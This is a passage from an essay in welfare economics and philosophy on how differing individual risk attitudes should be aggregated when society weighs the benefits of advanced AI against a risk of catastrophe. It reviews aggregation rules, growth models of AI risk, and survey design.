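Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, suggest that part of the problem is using a single number to describe risk preferences. They gave 658 young people in German schools coin-flip gambles for real money and measured three features of each person's utility curve: risk aversion; prudence, a preference for facing an unavoidable risk when one is richer; and temperance, a preference for spreading risks out instead of facing them together. Risk aversion was unrelated to health behavior or financial decisions, but prudence was related to both, and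 especially to addictive behavior such as obsessive smartphone use.

Under constant relative risk aversion, γ determines prudence and temperance as well as risk aversion. Schneider and Sutter note that common formulas of this kind impose links between these traits that don't match the data. We may therefore learn little from someone's γ in small gambles about the shape of their utility curve when consumption rises tenfold.

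General survey questions about willingness to take risks often predict behavior better than choices between gambles do. Schneider and Sutter found that this was because the answers also reflect prudence and temperance. But Pennings and Smidts (2000), in *Assessing the construct validity of risk attitude*, found that Dutch hog farmers' choices between lotteries predicted their market behavior better than an attitude scale did. The scale agreed better with what the farmers said about themselves.

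Some of the inconsistency between situations may have causes other than risk attitude. Weber and Milliman, in *Perceived Risk Attitudes*, found that people's preferences looked more stable after accounting for how risky each person thought the options were. Alaoui and Penta offer a different explanation. If extra money loses value for someone faster than extra leisure does, that person will be more cautious about money, even with the same attitude to pure risk in both. Low correlations between domains are therefore compatible with a stable intrinsic risk attitude, but they make it hard to infer that attitude from choices in a single domain.

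### How much can a low tolerance tell us?

Suppose a real person has the skeptic's tolerance of 13.0%. If they are neutral to risk in welfare and catastrophe is at −6, AI success adds 0.9 to their welfare. The table shows how other explanations of the same tolerance change that figure. It uses Dietrich's *ρ* for intrinsic risk attitude and a formula for distorted probabilities that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992. The formula gives about 51% for a two-thirds chance, as in the French experiment, and 67% for an 87% chance.

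| Explanation of a 13.0% tolerance | Welfare gain from AI success |
|---|---|
| Mild liking for risk in welfare (*ρ* = 0.1) | 0.65 |
| Neutral to risk in welfare | 0.9 |
| Mild dislike of risk in welfare (*ρ* = −0.1) | 1.32 |
| Losses count twice as much as equal gains | 1.8 |
| Typical distortion of probabilities | 2.9 |
| Stronger dislike of risk in welfare (*ρ* = −0.3) | 4.7 |

The attitudes in the table are not extreme. With a *ρ* of −0.3, a person finds a coin flip between gaining and losing one unit of welfare as bad as losing 0.15 units for certain. At about −0.33, the gain from AI success would reach 9, the enthusiast's figure when utility is welfare. Small differences in *ρ* matter this much because catastrophe is a large loss. Existing methods measure *ρ* poorly even for potato prices. A low tolerance is therefore only weak evidence that a person expects little from AI success,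 unless we also know how they treat risk and probability.

Applying any of these corrections to extinction requires further assumptions. The French students chose between sums they could gain, with stated chances of one third or two thirds, whereas people judging the AI gamble could lose everything, at a probability nobody knows. Crosetto points out that laboratory gambles usually have small stakes, known probabilities and no losses. People can also draw on experience to judge a price or an illness, but not to judge their own death or everyone else's. Their answers about extinction may also reflect concern for their children or for humanity. This would affect both *u* and *v*, so even if the two matched perfectly, they might measure how strongly a person wants to prevent extinction instead of how much welfare that person would lose.

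## What must society give up to keep risk attitudes out of the weights?

Suppose that economists could measure welfare without using gambles, and that their measurements supported the log-welfare reading of the running example. Catastrophe, the status quo and AI success would then have welfare levels of −6, 0 and 2.30 for everyone. Society could add up people's welfare instead of their vNM utilities, and nobody would count for more or less because of how they feel about risk. These totals would be enough to rank outcomes that are certain. To rank gambles, society would also need an attitude to risk, and every way of choosing one requires giving something up.

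### Adding expected welfare

The simplest rule adds up everyone's expected welfare. Since everyone has the same welfare levels, this rule gives a social threshold of 27.7% for any mix of people. In a society of skeptics facing a catastrophe probability of 20%, the gamble raises each person's expected welfare by 0.8 × 2.30 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.64, so the rule accepts it. But the skeptics have a tolerance of 13.0%, so they all want to refuse, and the rule therefore violates ex ante Pareto.

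The expected-welfare rule satisfies social rationality because it ranks lotteries by the expected value of a single quantity, total welfare. Dietrich points out that it also makes society neutral to risk in welfare, whatever its members' attitudes to risk. He thinks this may have some appeal for a utilitarian, who already adds welfare across people and would now add it across possible outcomes in the same way. But he finds neutrality questionable if everyone in the society is risk-averse.

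*Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) applies ex ante Pareto only when everyone has the same evidence and accepts the same probabilities, knows what is good for them, and has preferences that nobody could criticize as incoherent or unreasonable. This restriction sets aside the defense of the rule that people often misjudge risks, so society may overrule them for their own good. In the running example, the skeptics can meet all these conditions and still refuse. In real decisions about AI, people disagree about the odds, so violating ex ante Pareto would be less troubling.

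### Adding certainty equivalents

Society could instead add up each person's certainty equivalent, the certain level of welfare that person finds exactly as good as the gamble. People have higher certainty equivalents for the lotteries they prefer, so this rule satisfies ex ante Pareto. The threshold is 13.0% for a society of skeptics and 60% for a society of enthusiasts. Grant and colleagues' version of the impartial observer led to the same rule, with a threshold of 35.4% for one enthusiast and one skeptic.

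The drawback appears when people's outcomes can differ. Suppose two skeptics face a choice between two policies. Under the first, a coin flip decides whose consumption rises tenfold, and the other person's stays the same. Under the second, both people's consumption doubles.

| | Consumption if heads | Consumption if tails | Total welfare either way | Total of certainty equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
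| Coin flip | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Doubling | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Each skeptic finds the coin flip as good as consuming 1.82 for certain, which has a welfare of 0.60. The rule therefore chooses doubling, as both skeptics would. But the coin flip produces more total welfare however the coin lands. If society could choose again after the toss, it would be comparing certain outcomes and would prefer 10 and 1 to 2 and 2, so it would regret its original choice in both cases.

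No ranking that obeys expected-utility theory can do this, so the certainty-equivalent rule violates social rationality. Dietrich proves in general that the expected-welfare rule satisfies social rationality and the certainty-equivalent rule satisfies ex ante Pareto. He finds it hard to choose between them. Adding vNM utilities avoids the choice, since a person's expected utility equals the utility of their certainty equivalent. In his view, the choice is avoided only because vNM utility is a distorted measure of welfare.

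### The conflict goes beyond utilitarianism

The trouble may seem to come from adding welfare. Someone who cares about equality could consider 2 and 2 a better outcome than 10 and 1, and would then agree with the two skeptics.

Cibinel uses an example to show that this doesn't help. Two patients are moderately ill, each with a welfare of 0. One medicine would fully cure one of them, raising that patient's welfare to 10, and leave the other at 0, with each patient equally likely to be cured. Another medicine would partially cure both, raising each patient's welfare to 5. If both patients like risk, they prefer the first medicine, and if both dislike risk, they prefer the second. By ex ante Pareto, whichever medicine they both prefer is better.

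A medicine can be better only if it has a better outcome in at least one possible case. The first medicine's two outcomes are equally good, since they differ only in who is cured. So curing one patient is a better outcome than half-curing both if the patients like risk, and a worse one if they dislike it. But the patients' welfare in these outcomes is the same whichever attitude they have. Anyone who keeps ex ante Pareto must therefore give up welfarism, the view that only people's welfare matters to how good an outcome is.

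Cibinel also proves that giving up welfarism has its own drawback. A theory that respects people's choices under risk must either fail to respect the value of welfare in at least one important way, or give some people's welfare priority because of their risk attitudes, even in choices that involve no risk.

### Comparing two people who face the same risk

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, find a related conflict before anyone adds up anything. They ask how well off a person is, given the person's prospects and vNM utility function, and propose three principles:

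- **Statewise dominance.** If one person will be at least as well off as another however things turn out, the first person is at least as well off now.
- **Pareto.** For any one person, a lottery is better if it has a higher expected utility for that person.
- **Irrelevance of risk attitudes in the absence of risk.** If two people rank certain outcomes in the same way, they are equally well off whenever they have the same outcome for certain.

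The last principle matches the usual practice of economists who study the fair division of goods. They look at people's preferences between bundles of goods and don't consider their attitudes to risk.

The AI gamble shows why the three principles conflict. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 20%. The enthusiast and the skeptic rank catastrophe, the status quo and AI success in the same order, so they are equally well off in each outcome. Statewise dominance then implies that they are equally well off with the gamble. But the Pareto principle implies that the gamble is better than the status quo for the enthusiast and worse for the skeptic, which is impossible if they are equally well off in both.

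The proof works because, under the principles, risk attitudes matter before the risk is resolved but not afterward. If risk attitudes make no difference to how well off people are in any possible outcome, statewise dominance implies that those attitudes make no difference at all.

Fleurbaey and Zuber extend the result to whole societies. To avoid disputes about inequality, they apply the Pareto principle only to risks that leave everyone equally well off in each outcome. On the log-welfare reading, the AI gamble is such a risk. Because a society of enthusiasts and a society of skeptics get the same welfare from each outcome, the other two principles require both societies to make the same decision, while Pareto requires them to make opposite decisions.

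### Which principle should go?

If we give up statewise dominance, the other two principles leave certainty equivalents as the only measure of how well off people are. Fleurbaey and Zuber give an example with two equally likely states. One person will have an income of 10,000 in the first state and 40,000 in the second, and another will have 9,000 and 37,000. The first person is risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of income, so their certainty equivalent is 22,500. The second is risk-neutral, so theirs is 23,000. By this measure the first person is worse off, despite having more money in both states.

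A government that used this measure might plan an education program to make the next generation less risk-averse, at that generation's expense. The program could raise people's certainty equivalents while leaving them poorer in every state. Once the risk was resolved, the government would see only the cost and would want to cancel the program. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider this the least appealing solution, because it is odd to make a plan you are certain to abandon.

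A second option is to respect people's preferences between outcomes that are certain but not between gambles. Society then gives the same utility function to everyone who ranks the certain outcomes the same way, and maximizes its expected value. If that function is the logarithm of consumption, this is the expected-welfare rule. The objection is that the rule can greatly overestimate how well off cautious people are. At a catastrophe probability of 20%, it counts the gamble as a gain of 0.64 for a skeptic who would pay to avoid it.

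Fleurbaey and Zuber suggest a possible reply. Some people may be cautious because they think about threats, and others bold because they think about opportunities. If so, caution might not be a burden that society has to take into account. But Fleurbaey and Zuber know of no theory that tells society which utility function to use instead.

The remaining option is to let risk attitudes affect how well off people are, even when there is no risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber do this by scaling vNM utilities so that risk aversion is a burden. A cautious person who has been lucky then counts as worse off than an equally lucky bold person. They regard both this option and the common utility function as reasonable, but only the common utility function keeps risk attitudes out of the weights.

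*Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2016) proposes a compromise and applies it to unemployment benefits and catastrophic climate change. For each possible outcome, society first finds an equal distribution that it considers just as good. It then uses people's own vNM utilities to evaluate the risk that remains. In the example with two skeptics, suppose society ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. The split of 10 and 1 is then as good as 3.16 for each person, and so is the reverse split. The coin flip therefore involves no risk for society, which prefers it to doubling.

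This method satisfies social rationality and respects unanimous preferences when everyone shares the same fate. It overrules the two skeptics only because their risks involve inequality. But everyone already shares the same fate in the AI gamble, so the first step changes nothing. Society again has to add vNM utilities using weights that someone must choose. Fleurbaey and Zuber concede that their impossibility result undermines the compromise if people's preferences or society's membership can change.

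### Giving society the average attitude to risk

Dietrich proposes a different response, which he calls risk-impartial utilitarianism. Society ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare and adopts the average of its members' intrinsic risk attitudes, so it need not be neutral to risk in total welfare. If *W* is total welfare and *ρ* is the average attitude, society maximizes the expected value of (*e*^(*ρW*) − 1)/*ρ*, which has the same form as Dietrich's formula for one person's utility. The rule satisfies social rationality and gives everyone's risk attitude the same weight in the average. With one enthusiast and one skeptic, whose attitudes over consumption are 1 and −1, the average is 0, and society is neutral. If it were also neutral about catastrophe, its threshold would be 27.7%.

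Suppose everyone has a *ρ* of −1, and a shared gamble will either raise or lower everyone's welfare by one unit. If society has only one person, winning raises that person's utility by 1 − *e*^(−1) = 0.632, and losing lowers it by *e* − 1 = 1.718. The person accepts the gamble if the chance of losing is below 0.632/(0.632 + 1.718), or about 27%.

With ten such people, total welfare rises or falls by ten. The social gain is 1 − *e*^(−10), almost exactly 1, and the loss is *e*^10 − 1, or about 22,000. Society accepts the gamble only if the chance of losing is below about 0.005%. If the chance is 10%, all ten people want to go ahead and society refuses. Society then violates ex ante Pareto even though its members are identical, win or lose together, and have the same attitude to risk as society does.

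This is because *ρ* measures a person's attitude to gains and losses of a given size. A person with a *ρ* of −1 who stood to lose ten units would be extremely cautious, but each of these people stands to lose only one. Applying their attitude to the total treats them as a single person with ten times as much at stake. For *n* identical people with a *ρ* of −1, the threshold is 1/(1 + *e*^*n*).

Mixed societies have the same problem. If five of the ten people have a *ρ* of 1 and the other five a *ρ* of −1, society is neutral and its threshold is 50%. If one person changes from liking risk to disliking it, the average falls only to −0.2, but the threshold falls to 11.9%, well below the 27% that the most cautious members tolerate. In a society of millions, even a very small average aversion would rule out almost any shared risk of this kind.

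Applying *ρ* to average welfare instead of total welfare only partly repairs the rule. For a fixed population, this doesn't change how society ranks riskless outcomes, and the ten identical people get a threshold of 27%, as they should. But if we add ninety people with the same risk attitude whom the gamble doesn't affect, average welfare rises or falls by only 0.1, so the threshold goes up to 47.5%. If the chance of losing is 40%, the ten people at risk all refuse the gamble, the other ninety are indifferent, and society accepts it. Whether we use the total or the average, society's attitude to risk has the wrong strength for some groups of people.

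### Letting risk attitudes count on purpose

Some philosophers instead accept that risk attitudes should affect how much people count. Dietrich points out that if everyone is equally averse to risk in welfare, adding up vNM utilities means adding up a concave function of each person's welfare. This gives more weight to gains for the worse off, so in his view Harsanyi was defending prioritarianism when he thought he was defending utilitarianism. If people have different risk attitudes, a different function applies to each person's welfare. Dietrich thinks this would tend to favor transfers to risk-averse people and that rewarding risk aversion "seems ethically unjustified". He credits Cibinel with defending a version of the idea, the Risk-Priority View.

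On this view, how much welfare a person has is a fact independent of their choices under risk, but society still adds vNM utilities. A person's utility measures how much their welfare matters to society, not how much welfare they have. The view keeps both ex ante Pareto and social rationality. With utilities scaled as usual, so that both people have a marginal utility of 1 in the status quo, the threshold is still 45.2%.

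The main objection is that the view violates anonymity, the principle that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare. Suppose the enthusiast and the skeptic are both poor, with a welfare of −1, and society can raise one of them to 0. On the usual scale, helping the skeptic adds 1.72 to the sum, while helping the enthusiast adds only 0.63. If both are instead at 0 and society can raise one of them to 1, the numbers are reversed. Society therefore helps the skeptic when they are both badly off and the enthusiast when they are both well off, even though no gambles are involved. A utilitarian or an ordinary prioritarian would be indifferent between them in both cases.

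A defender can say that the view is impartial in another sense, because a person's identity makes no difference. If the enthusiast and the skeptic exchanged risk attitudes, society would also exchange its treatment of them. The defender can add that both people would agree to this treatment in advance, if they didn't yet know whether they would be poor or well off and the two outcomes were equally likely.

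| Society's plan | Enthusiast's welfare | Skeptic's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin to decide whom to help | −1 (25%), 0 (50%) or 1 (25%) | −1 (25%), 0 (50%) or 1 (25%) |
| Help the skeptic if both are poor, the enthusiast if both are well off | −1 (50%) or 1 (50%) | 0 for certain |

Both plans give each person an expected welfare of 0. The second gives the enthusiast a wider spread of outcomes and the skeptic certainty, so both prefer it. If both then turn out poor, society can tell the enthusiast that it is helping the skeptic under a general policy the enthusiast had reason to accept.

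This argument depends on the chance of being poor. If that chance is above 73%, the enthusiast prefers the coin toss, because the second plan would probably leave them without help. If it is below 27%, the skeptic prefers the coin toss. The argument also relies on an agreement that nobody made. An enthusiast who has always been poor could reply that they never had a chance to benefit from the other half of the plan.

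Another defense appeals to responsibility. Imagine that a storm is coming, and two people each have a 50% chance of being struck by lightning if they stay at home. One goes surfing because it is more fun, which raises that person's chance to 75%. Lightning strikes both, and we can treat only one. Many people would help the one who stayed at home, even if they knew that lightning would have struck the surfer at home too. The surfer's choice to take more risk seems to be what matters.

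The Risk-Priority View extends this to people who have not taken any particular gamble. A risk attitude is a general plan for how to choose under risk, so having a bold one makes bad outcomes more likely over a lifetime. When a rock falls through someone's roof, the defender thinks helping them is less urgent if they are bold than if they are cautious. This case is much weaker than the surfer's, because the surfer did something risky, while the person under the roof may never have acted on their attitude. It is also doubtful that people choose their risk attitudes, which Dietrich treats as traits of character.

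Someone who accepts these arguments may still think the hundredfold difference in weight after AI success is too large. Another proposal matches risk-averse people's utilities to a risk-neutral person's at a moderately bad level of welfare, and risk-seeking people's at a moderately good level. Risk-averse people then have priority below the lower level, risk-seeking people above the higher one, and risk-neutral people in between. This would change the weights, but someone still has to decide where to set the two levels.

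### Deferring to people who may never exist

Often we don't know the risk attitudes of the people a decision affects. Lara Buchak argues that we should then assume the most cautious reasonable attitude, so that nobody can complain that we took too much risk on their behalf. She applies this to decisions that mainly affect future people, such as climate policy (Mogensen 2024, *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*).

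Buchak suggests that it is reasonable to care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. At five times, her rank-dependent theory gives a 50% chance of the better outcome a weight of 1/6. If we extend this to other probabilities by raising each one to the power of 2.58, which turns 1/2 into about 1/6, the tolerance for the AI gamble falls from 27.7% to 11.8%.

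However, we can apply a cautious attitude to a group in two ways. We can work out how good the gamble is for each person, given that person's attitude, and then combine the results, or we can find the total welfare in each outcome and apply a collective attitude to the total. Mogensen shows the difference with a lottery of 100 tickets and two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who are equally rich and have the same cautious attitude. The prizes are in millions of dollars.

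| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E: Afryea | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Gamble E: Beom-seok | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble F: Afryea | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble F: Beom-seok | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Both people have the preferences that Allais found. Afryea prefers a certain million to a gamble with a small chance of nothing. Beom-seok, who will probably get nothing either way, prefers a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. So both prefer gamble F. But for every ticket, the two gambles give the same pair of prizes and differ at most in who gets which. Total welfare is therefore the same under both gambles whichever ticket is drawn, so a society that considers only total welfare is indifferent between them, however cautious it is.

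Mogensen argues that if we respect people's risk attitudes because our choices must be justifiable to them, we have to choose F. Since F doesn't lead to better outcomes, the reason must be something like respect for people's authority over their own lives. Overruling them would resemble paternalism, and might be even harder to justify, since we wouldn't be claiming to know better than they do. A strict consequentialist, who thinks that only the value of outcomes matters, can't accept this reason.

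The philosopher Richard Pettigrew disagrees. He thinks we must justify our choice of a collective risk attitude to the people affected, but not every decision that follows from it. If morality determines how good each outcome is and the evidence determines the probabilities, only the risk attitude is left open, and people can have a say in that. Pettigrew combines people's attitudes, gives more weight to the cautious ones, and applies the result to total welfare. Mogensen replies that this would be a poor answer to Afryea and Beom-seok if we chose E. We could tell them that E is as good as F by their shared attitude, but that would be true whatever their attitude was, so we would have shown no regard for it.

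The dispute matters because Pettigrew uses his method to argue that a cautious total utilitarian might have to prefer human extinction. Humanity's survival is a gamble because the long-run future could be very good or very bad, and a cautious attitude gives more weight to the bad possibilities. In the AI gamble, catastrophe is the worst outcome, so caution counts against going ahead. If we added a future worse than extinction, caution could count in favor of an option that led to extinction.

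Mogensen thinks respect for people's risk attitudes can't support such conclusions, because it requires us to work out how good a gamble is for each person separately. That isn't possible for someone who exists in only some of the outcomes, since they have no level of welfare in the others. Mogensen finds it no more believable that people who never exist have a welfare of 0 than that logic has a temperature. We can still calculate total welfare by adding up the welfare of whoever exists in each outcome, but looking only at the total failed to respect Afryea and Beom-seok.

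Society could defer only to the risk attitudes of people who will exist whatever it chooses, and treat the interests of possible future people as a separate moral consideration. Mogensen finds this reasonable, but notes that it makes other people's risk attitudes largely irrelevant to decisions about the distant future. In the AI gamble, society could then defer to the skeptics alive today about the risk to their own lives, but their caution would not determine how to weigh the lives that a catastrophe would prevent.

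## How far do models and surveys of AI risk depend on this problem?

Economists who weigh faster growth from AI against the risk of extinction mostly assume that everyone is alike, so they don't have to choose between people's attitudes to risk. Much of this work starts from a model by Jones, which gives all of society one utility function with one value of γ. That value determines both how quickly extra consumption loses its value and how large a risk of extinction society will accept in exchange for more consumption.

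### How γ sets the accepted risk

In the simplest version of the model, society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year brings 10% growth and a 1% chance that everyone dies. Another year is worthwhile as long as

(chance of extinction) × (value of a year of life) ≤ growth rate,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of annual consumption. With these numbers, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. It is worth six times today, and the figure rises as people get richer because they have less use for further consumption. If *c* is consumption relative to today, the value is 6 + ln *c* when γ = 1 and 7*c* − 1 when γ = 2. Consumption must rise 55-fold before the value reaches ten in the first case, but by only 57% in the second.

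| γ | Rise in consumption before society stops | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, for any of these values of γ. The expected loss in the first year is 2% × 6, or 12% of annual consumption, and the gain is 10%. The value of γ matters once the gains are large.

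Suppose economists have estimated that γ is 2 for everyone. If utility is welfare, society should stop at a total risk of 4%. On Dietrich's version of the log-welfare reading, half of that γ is a dislike of risk in welfare, and death lowers a person's welfare by 1.95 units. The value of a year of life is then 1.95 + ln *c*, and it reaches ten after about 80 years of AI growth. A planner who maximized expected welfare would accept a 55% risk of extinction, even though everyone wanted to stop at 4%.

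The highest acceptable one-time risk depends much less on γ if AI also lengthens life. In Jones's fuller model, halving mortality increases life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This raises the acceptable risk from 35% to 57% when γ is just above 1, from 4.9% to 29% when it is 2, and from 1.9% to 27% when it is 3. Extra years of life don't lose value as consumption rises, so a high γ doesn't reduce this part of the benefit.

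In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people already alive and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, including in models where utility is a concave function of healthy years of life. As with a concave function of money, the concavity could mean that later years add less welfare, or that people dislike gambling with their lifespans.

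### One person in place of many

When everyone has the same utility function, the choice of units doesn't matter, because multiplying everyone's utilities by ten changes no decision. Jones's calculation doesn't depend on the size of the population for the same reason. If γ varies between people, someone has to choose the units for each person's utility, and using an average γ does not avoid that choice.

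No single γ represents a society of equal numbers of enthusiasts and skeptics for both the tenfold and the hundredfold AI gamble. The social threshold is a weighted mean of people's tolerances. If everyone counts equally on the 0-to-1 scale, the threshold is 36.5% for the tenfold gamble, which is the tolerance of a person with a γ of about 0.67. For the hundredfold gamble it is 54.2%, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.82. Other weights would give other values. An economist might represent this society by the moderate, whose γ of 1 equals the society's average, but the moderate's tolerance for the tenfold gamble is only 27.7%.

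### Later models keep the single planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept to develop AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their baseline, AI raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30% but may kill everyone immediately. The planner accepts a risk of up to 0.28% with a γ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year. The limit is 45% with a γ of 1 and about one in 87,000 with a γ of 2.

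These differences come partly from γ and partly from how each paper values a year of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero both at subsistence and at death, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. When γ is above 1, this makes a year of life enormously valuable. Jones instead adjusts the utility function for each γ so that a year of life is always worth six times annual consumption. The last column of the table applies Jones's figure to Growiec and Prettner's baseline.

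| γ | Highest acceptable risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 10.8 | 58.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 432 | 15.8% |
| 2 | 0.00115% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

Most of the effect in the second column comes from the value of life, which economists can estimate separately. The column alone therefore doesn't show that a slightly more cautious society should refuse almost any risk.

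Growiec and Prettner also point out that γ governs people's willingness to shift consumption over time, so this one number measures three things. They say it is unclear how differences between people would combine, and that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the decision. If those people are unusually willing to take risks, "humanity as a whole" may act as if it were much less risk-averse than the average person.

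A high γ can also be a reason to expect growth to make society safer. In an earlier version of their model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let a planner give up some consumption each year to reduce the risk from existing technology. The best policy, whenever it restricts technology at all, sets the annual risk at

*C*^(1−γ) / (β*V*),

where *C* is consumption, *V* is the value of the future and β measures how strongly risk responds to policy. If γ is 2, a tenfold rise in consumption cuts the risk the planner accepts to a tenth or less. If γ is 1, the risk falls only as *V* grows. The updated version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may be high. Growing more slowly than that would mean both less consumption and more risk. But there is still only one planner, and the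 speed at which danger falls depends on whose γ the planner adopts.

A model can avoid the problem by keeping risk and benefits in separate units. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Under one policy, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, and the probability of catastrophe is 8% if safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work. The probability is 75% if the company goes at full speed and its safety research has typical productivity. Gan doesn't convert risk into service value, so this comparison doesn't require γ.

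A regulator still has to choose how much risk to allow. Gan discusses a proposed limit of about 1% a month. Over the 30 months that development may take in the model, a constant 1% monthly risk compounds to a 26% chance of catastrophe, which is twice the skeptic's tolerance and less than half the enthusiast's.

The problem also matters less when governments decide how much to spend on removing a small risk. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), Andrew Leigh reports that a later model by Jones supports spending over 8% of GDP on reducing AI risk, even if people care only about themselves. The enthusiast and the skeptic would give up nearly the same share of consumption to remove a 1% chance of catastrophe. But to remove a 10% chance, the enthusiast would give up 60% and the skeptic only 37.5%, because large cuts in consumption hurt the skeptic more.

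### Models in which people differ

Economists often decide how much society should pay to reduce inequality by imagining a person who doesn't know whose place they will take. This treats inequality as a lottery and aversion to inequality as aversion to risk. In *Welfare Analysis with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences*, Eden (2020) asks whose preferences we should use to evaluate this lottery if people disagree about risk. Eden proposes finding each person's certainty equivalent, making a new lottery from those amounts, and repeating the process.

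If one person consumes 10 and the other 1, the enthusiast finds an equal chance of being either person as good as consuming 5.5 for certain, and the skeptic finds it as good as 1.82. For an equal chance of 5.5 or 1.82, their answers are 3.66 and 2.73. Repeating this step gives 3.20 and 3.13, and the answers converge on 3.16, which is also the moderate's answer to the original lottery.

Eden's article is about inequality, but we can apply the procedure to the AI gamble by first finding the consumption level that each person considers as good as the gamble. The social threshold is then 45.2%, the same as when we add utilities with equal marginal utility in the status quo. The procedure needs no common unit of utility because it compares people by their consumption. It therefore treats equal consumption as equally good for everyone, which someone who thinks utility is welfare would dispute.

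People can also differ in what they stand to gain. In Chen (2026), *Hedging the Singularity*, AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, while the owners of private AI companies get the rest. Household consumption falls by 25%. A skeptic in such a household would oppose AI even if it carried no risk of extinction, because success would lower their utility from 0 to −0.33. (An AI system wrote most of the paper, and Chen's preface warns that its formal result about households blocking AI is incorrect as written. The example here uses only the assumptions about who gains.)

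A person's γ describes only their attitude to known odds, but for AI, people may also react differently to not knowing the odds. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) covers this kind of disagreement, as does earlier work by Mudekereza. In one case, people consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected utility across that range. The result for this case limits which probabilities society may consider when it combines their preferences.

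### What surveys ask

A survey could measure tolerance directly by asking what probability of catastrophe people would accept for a given prize. The informal web page *should we build asi* comes close to this by describing a global vote on building superintelligence, with a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance that everyone dies. In the utopia, all diseases are cured, people live as long as they want and everyone is richer than the richest person alive today. The page's visitors are not a chosen sample, so their votes could not show how tolerance varies across a population.

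In the running example with the tenfold prize, a single question at 10% would also fail to distinguish the enthusiast from the skeptic. Both would vote yes, although one would accept more than four times as much risk as the other. To tell them apart, the question would have to use a probability between 13.0% and 60%.

Expert surveys more often ask how likely a catastrophe is. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half the respondents to one large survey of AI researchers put the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports individual estimates ranging from near zero to 99%. Its own survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. These estimates don't show how much risk a person would accept.

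People's answers to polls about worry or the preferred pace of AI development depend on both how likely they think catastrophe is and how much risk they will tolerate. An enthusiast who thinks the probability of catastrophe is 70% wants to stop, while a skeptic who thinks it is 1% wants to go ahead. A pollster who saw only these answers might conclude that the enthusiast is more cautious.

Even if every respondent gave an accurate tolerance, a headline figure for "the risk the public would accept" would depend on how the pollster combined the answers. The mean tolerance is the social threshold of a rule that gives everyone equal weight on the 0-to-1 scale. The median is the point at which a majority stops supporting the gamble. For 100 enthusiasts and 101 skeptics, the mean is 36.4% and the median is 13.0%.

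### Different tolerances with the same γ

Two people with the same utility function for consumption can have very different tolerances. Jones notes that poor people should be more willing to gamble on AI because extra consumption is worth more to them. The table shows how this and other differences would change the skeptic's tolerance for the tenfold gamble. The lifespan rows count each year of life equally, however far in the future it is.

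| The skeptic's situation | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| As in the running example | 13.0% |
| Consumes half as much today | 26.5% |
| Has 40 years left to live, and AI success would add ten | 30.4% |
| Has ten years left to live, and AI success would add ten | 56.5% |
| Finds catastrophe twice as bad because of concern for others | 7.0% |

An old skeptic who expects AI to extend their life tolerates almost as much AI risk as the enthusiast, whose tolerance is 60%, though neither γ nor the skeptic's attitude to risk in welfare has changed. Satisfaction with the present affects tolerance in the same way as income, since a person who is ill or unhappy has less to lose and may have more to gain.

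Concern for others could raise or lower a person's tolerance for risk. Someone may refuse the gamble because it endangers their children, or accept it because it could help people in poverty. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than of human extinction because their descendants can outlive them. Jones's model leaves out this difference by treating the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction.

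The question supplies the probability, but respondents may not accept it, so their own beliefs about the odds may still affect their stated tolerance. Someone who would tolerate a 20% risk will vote no at 10% if they assume the true figure is three times as high. Respondents may also doubt that AI could deliver the promised wealth, or that they would get a share of it.

### How a survey could separate the causes

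A survey would first have to describe the outcomes in enough detail that all respondents imagined the same thing. Respondents would need to know how rich and healthy people would be, how long they would live, who would share the benefits and when. They would need an equally clear description of "catastrophe", because the expert survey grouped extinction with permanent disempowerment, and some people would find disempowerment much less bad than extinction.

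Researchers could then vary the probability until each person was indifferent. They should ask separately what the person thinks the real odds are and whether they used the stated odds when answering. The wording should not suggest a right answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the large expert survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective.

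Researchers could find out what people are gambling for by offering some respondents only higher consumption and others only a longer life. They could also compare the shared gamble with a private one, in which the respondent alone would gain the prize or die. If the same person accepts a 20% risk in the private gamble but only a 10% risk in the shared one, the difference suggests concern for other people. Questions about age, health, income, children and satisfaction with life would help explain the remaining variation.

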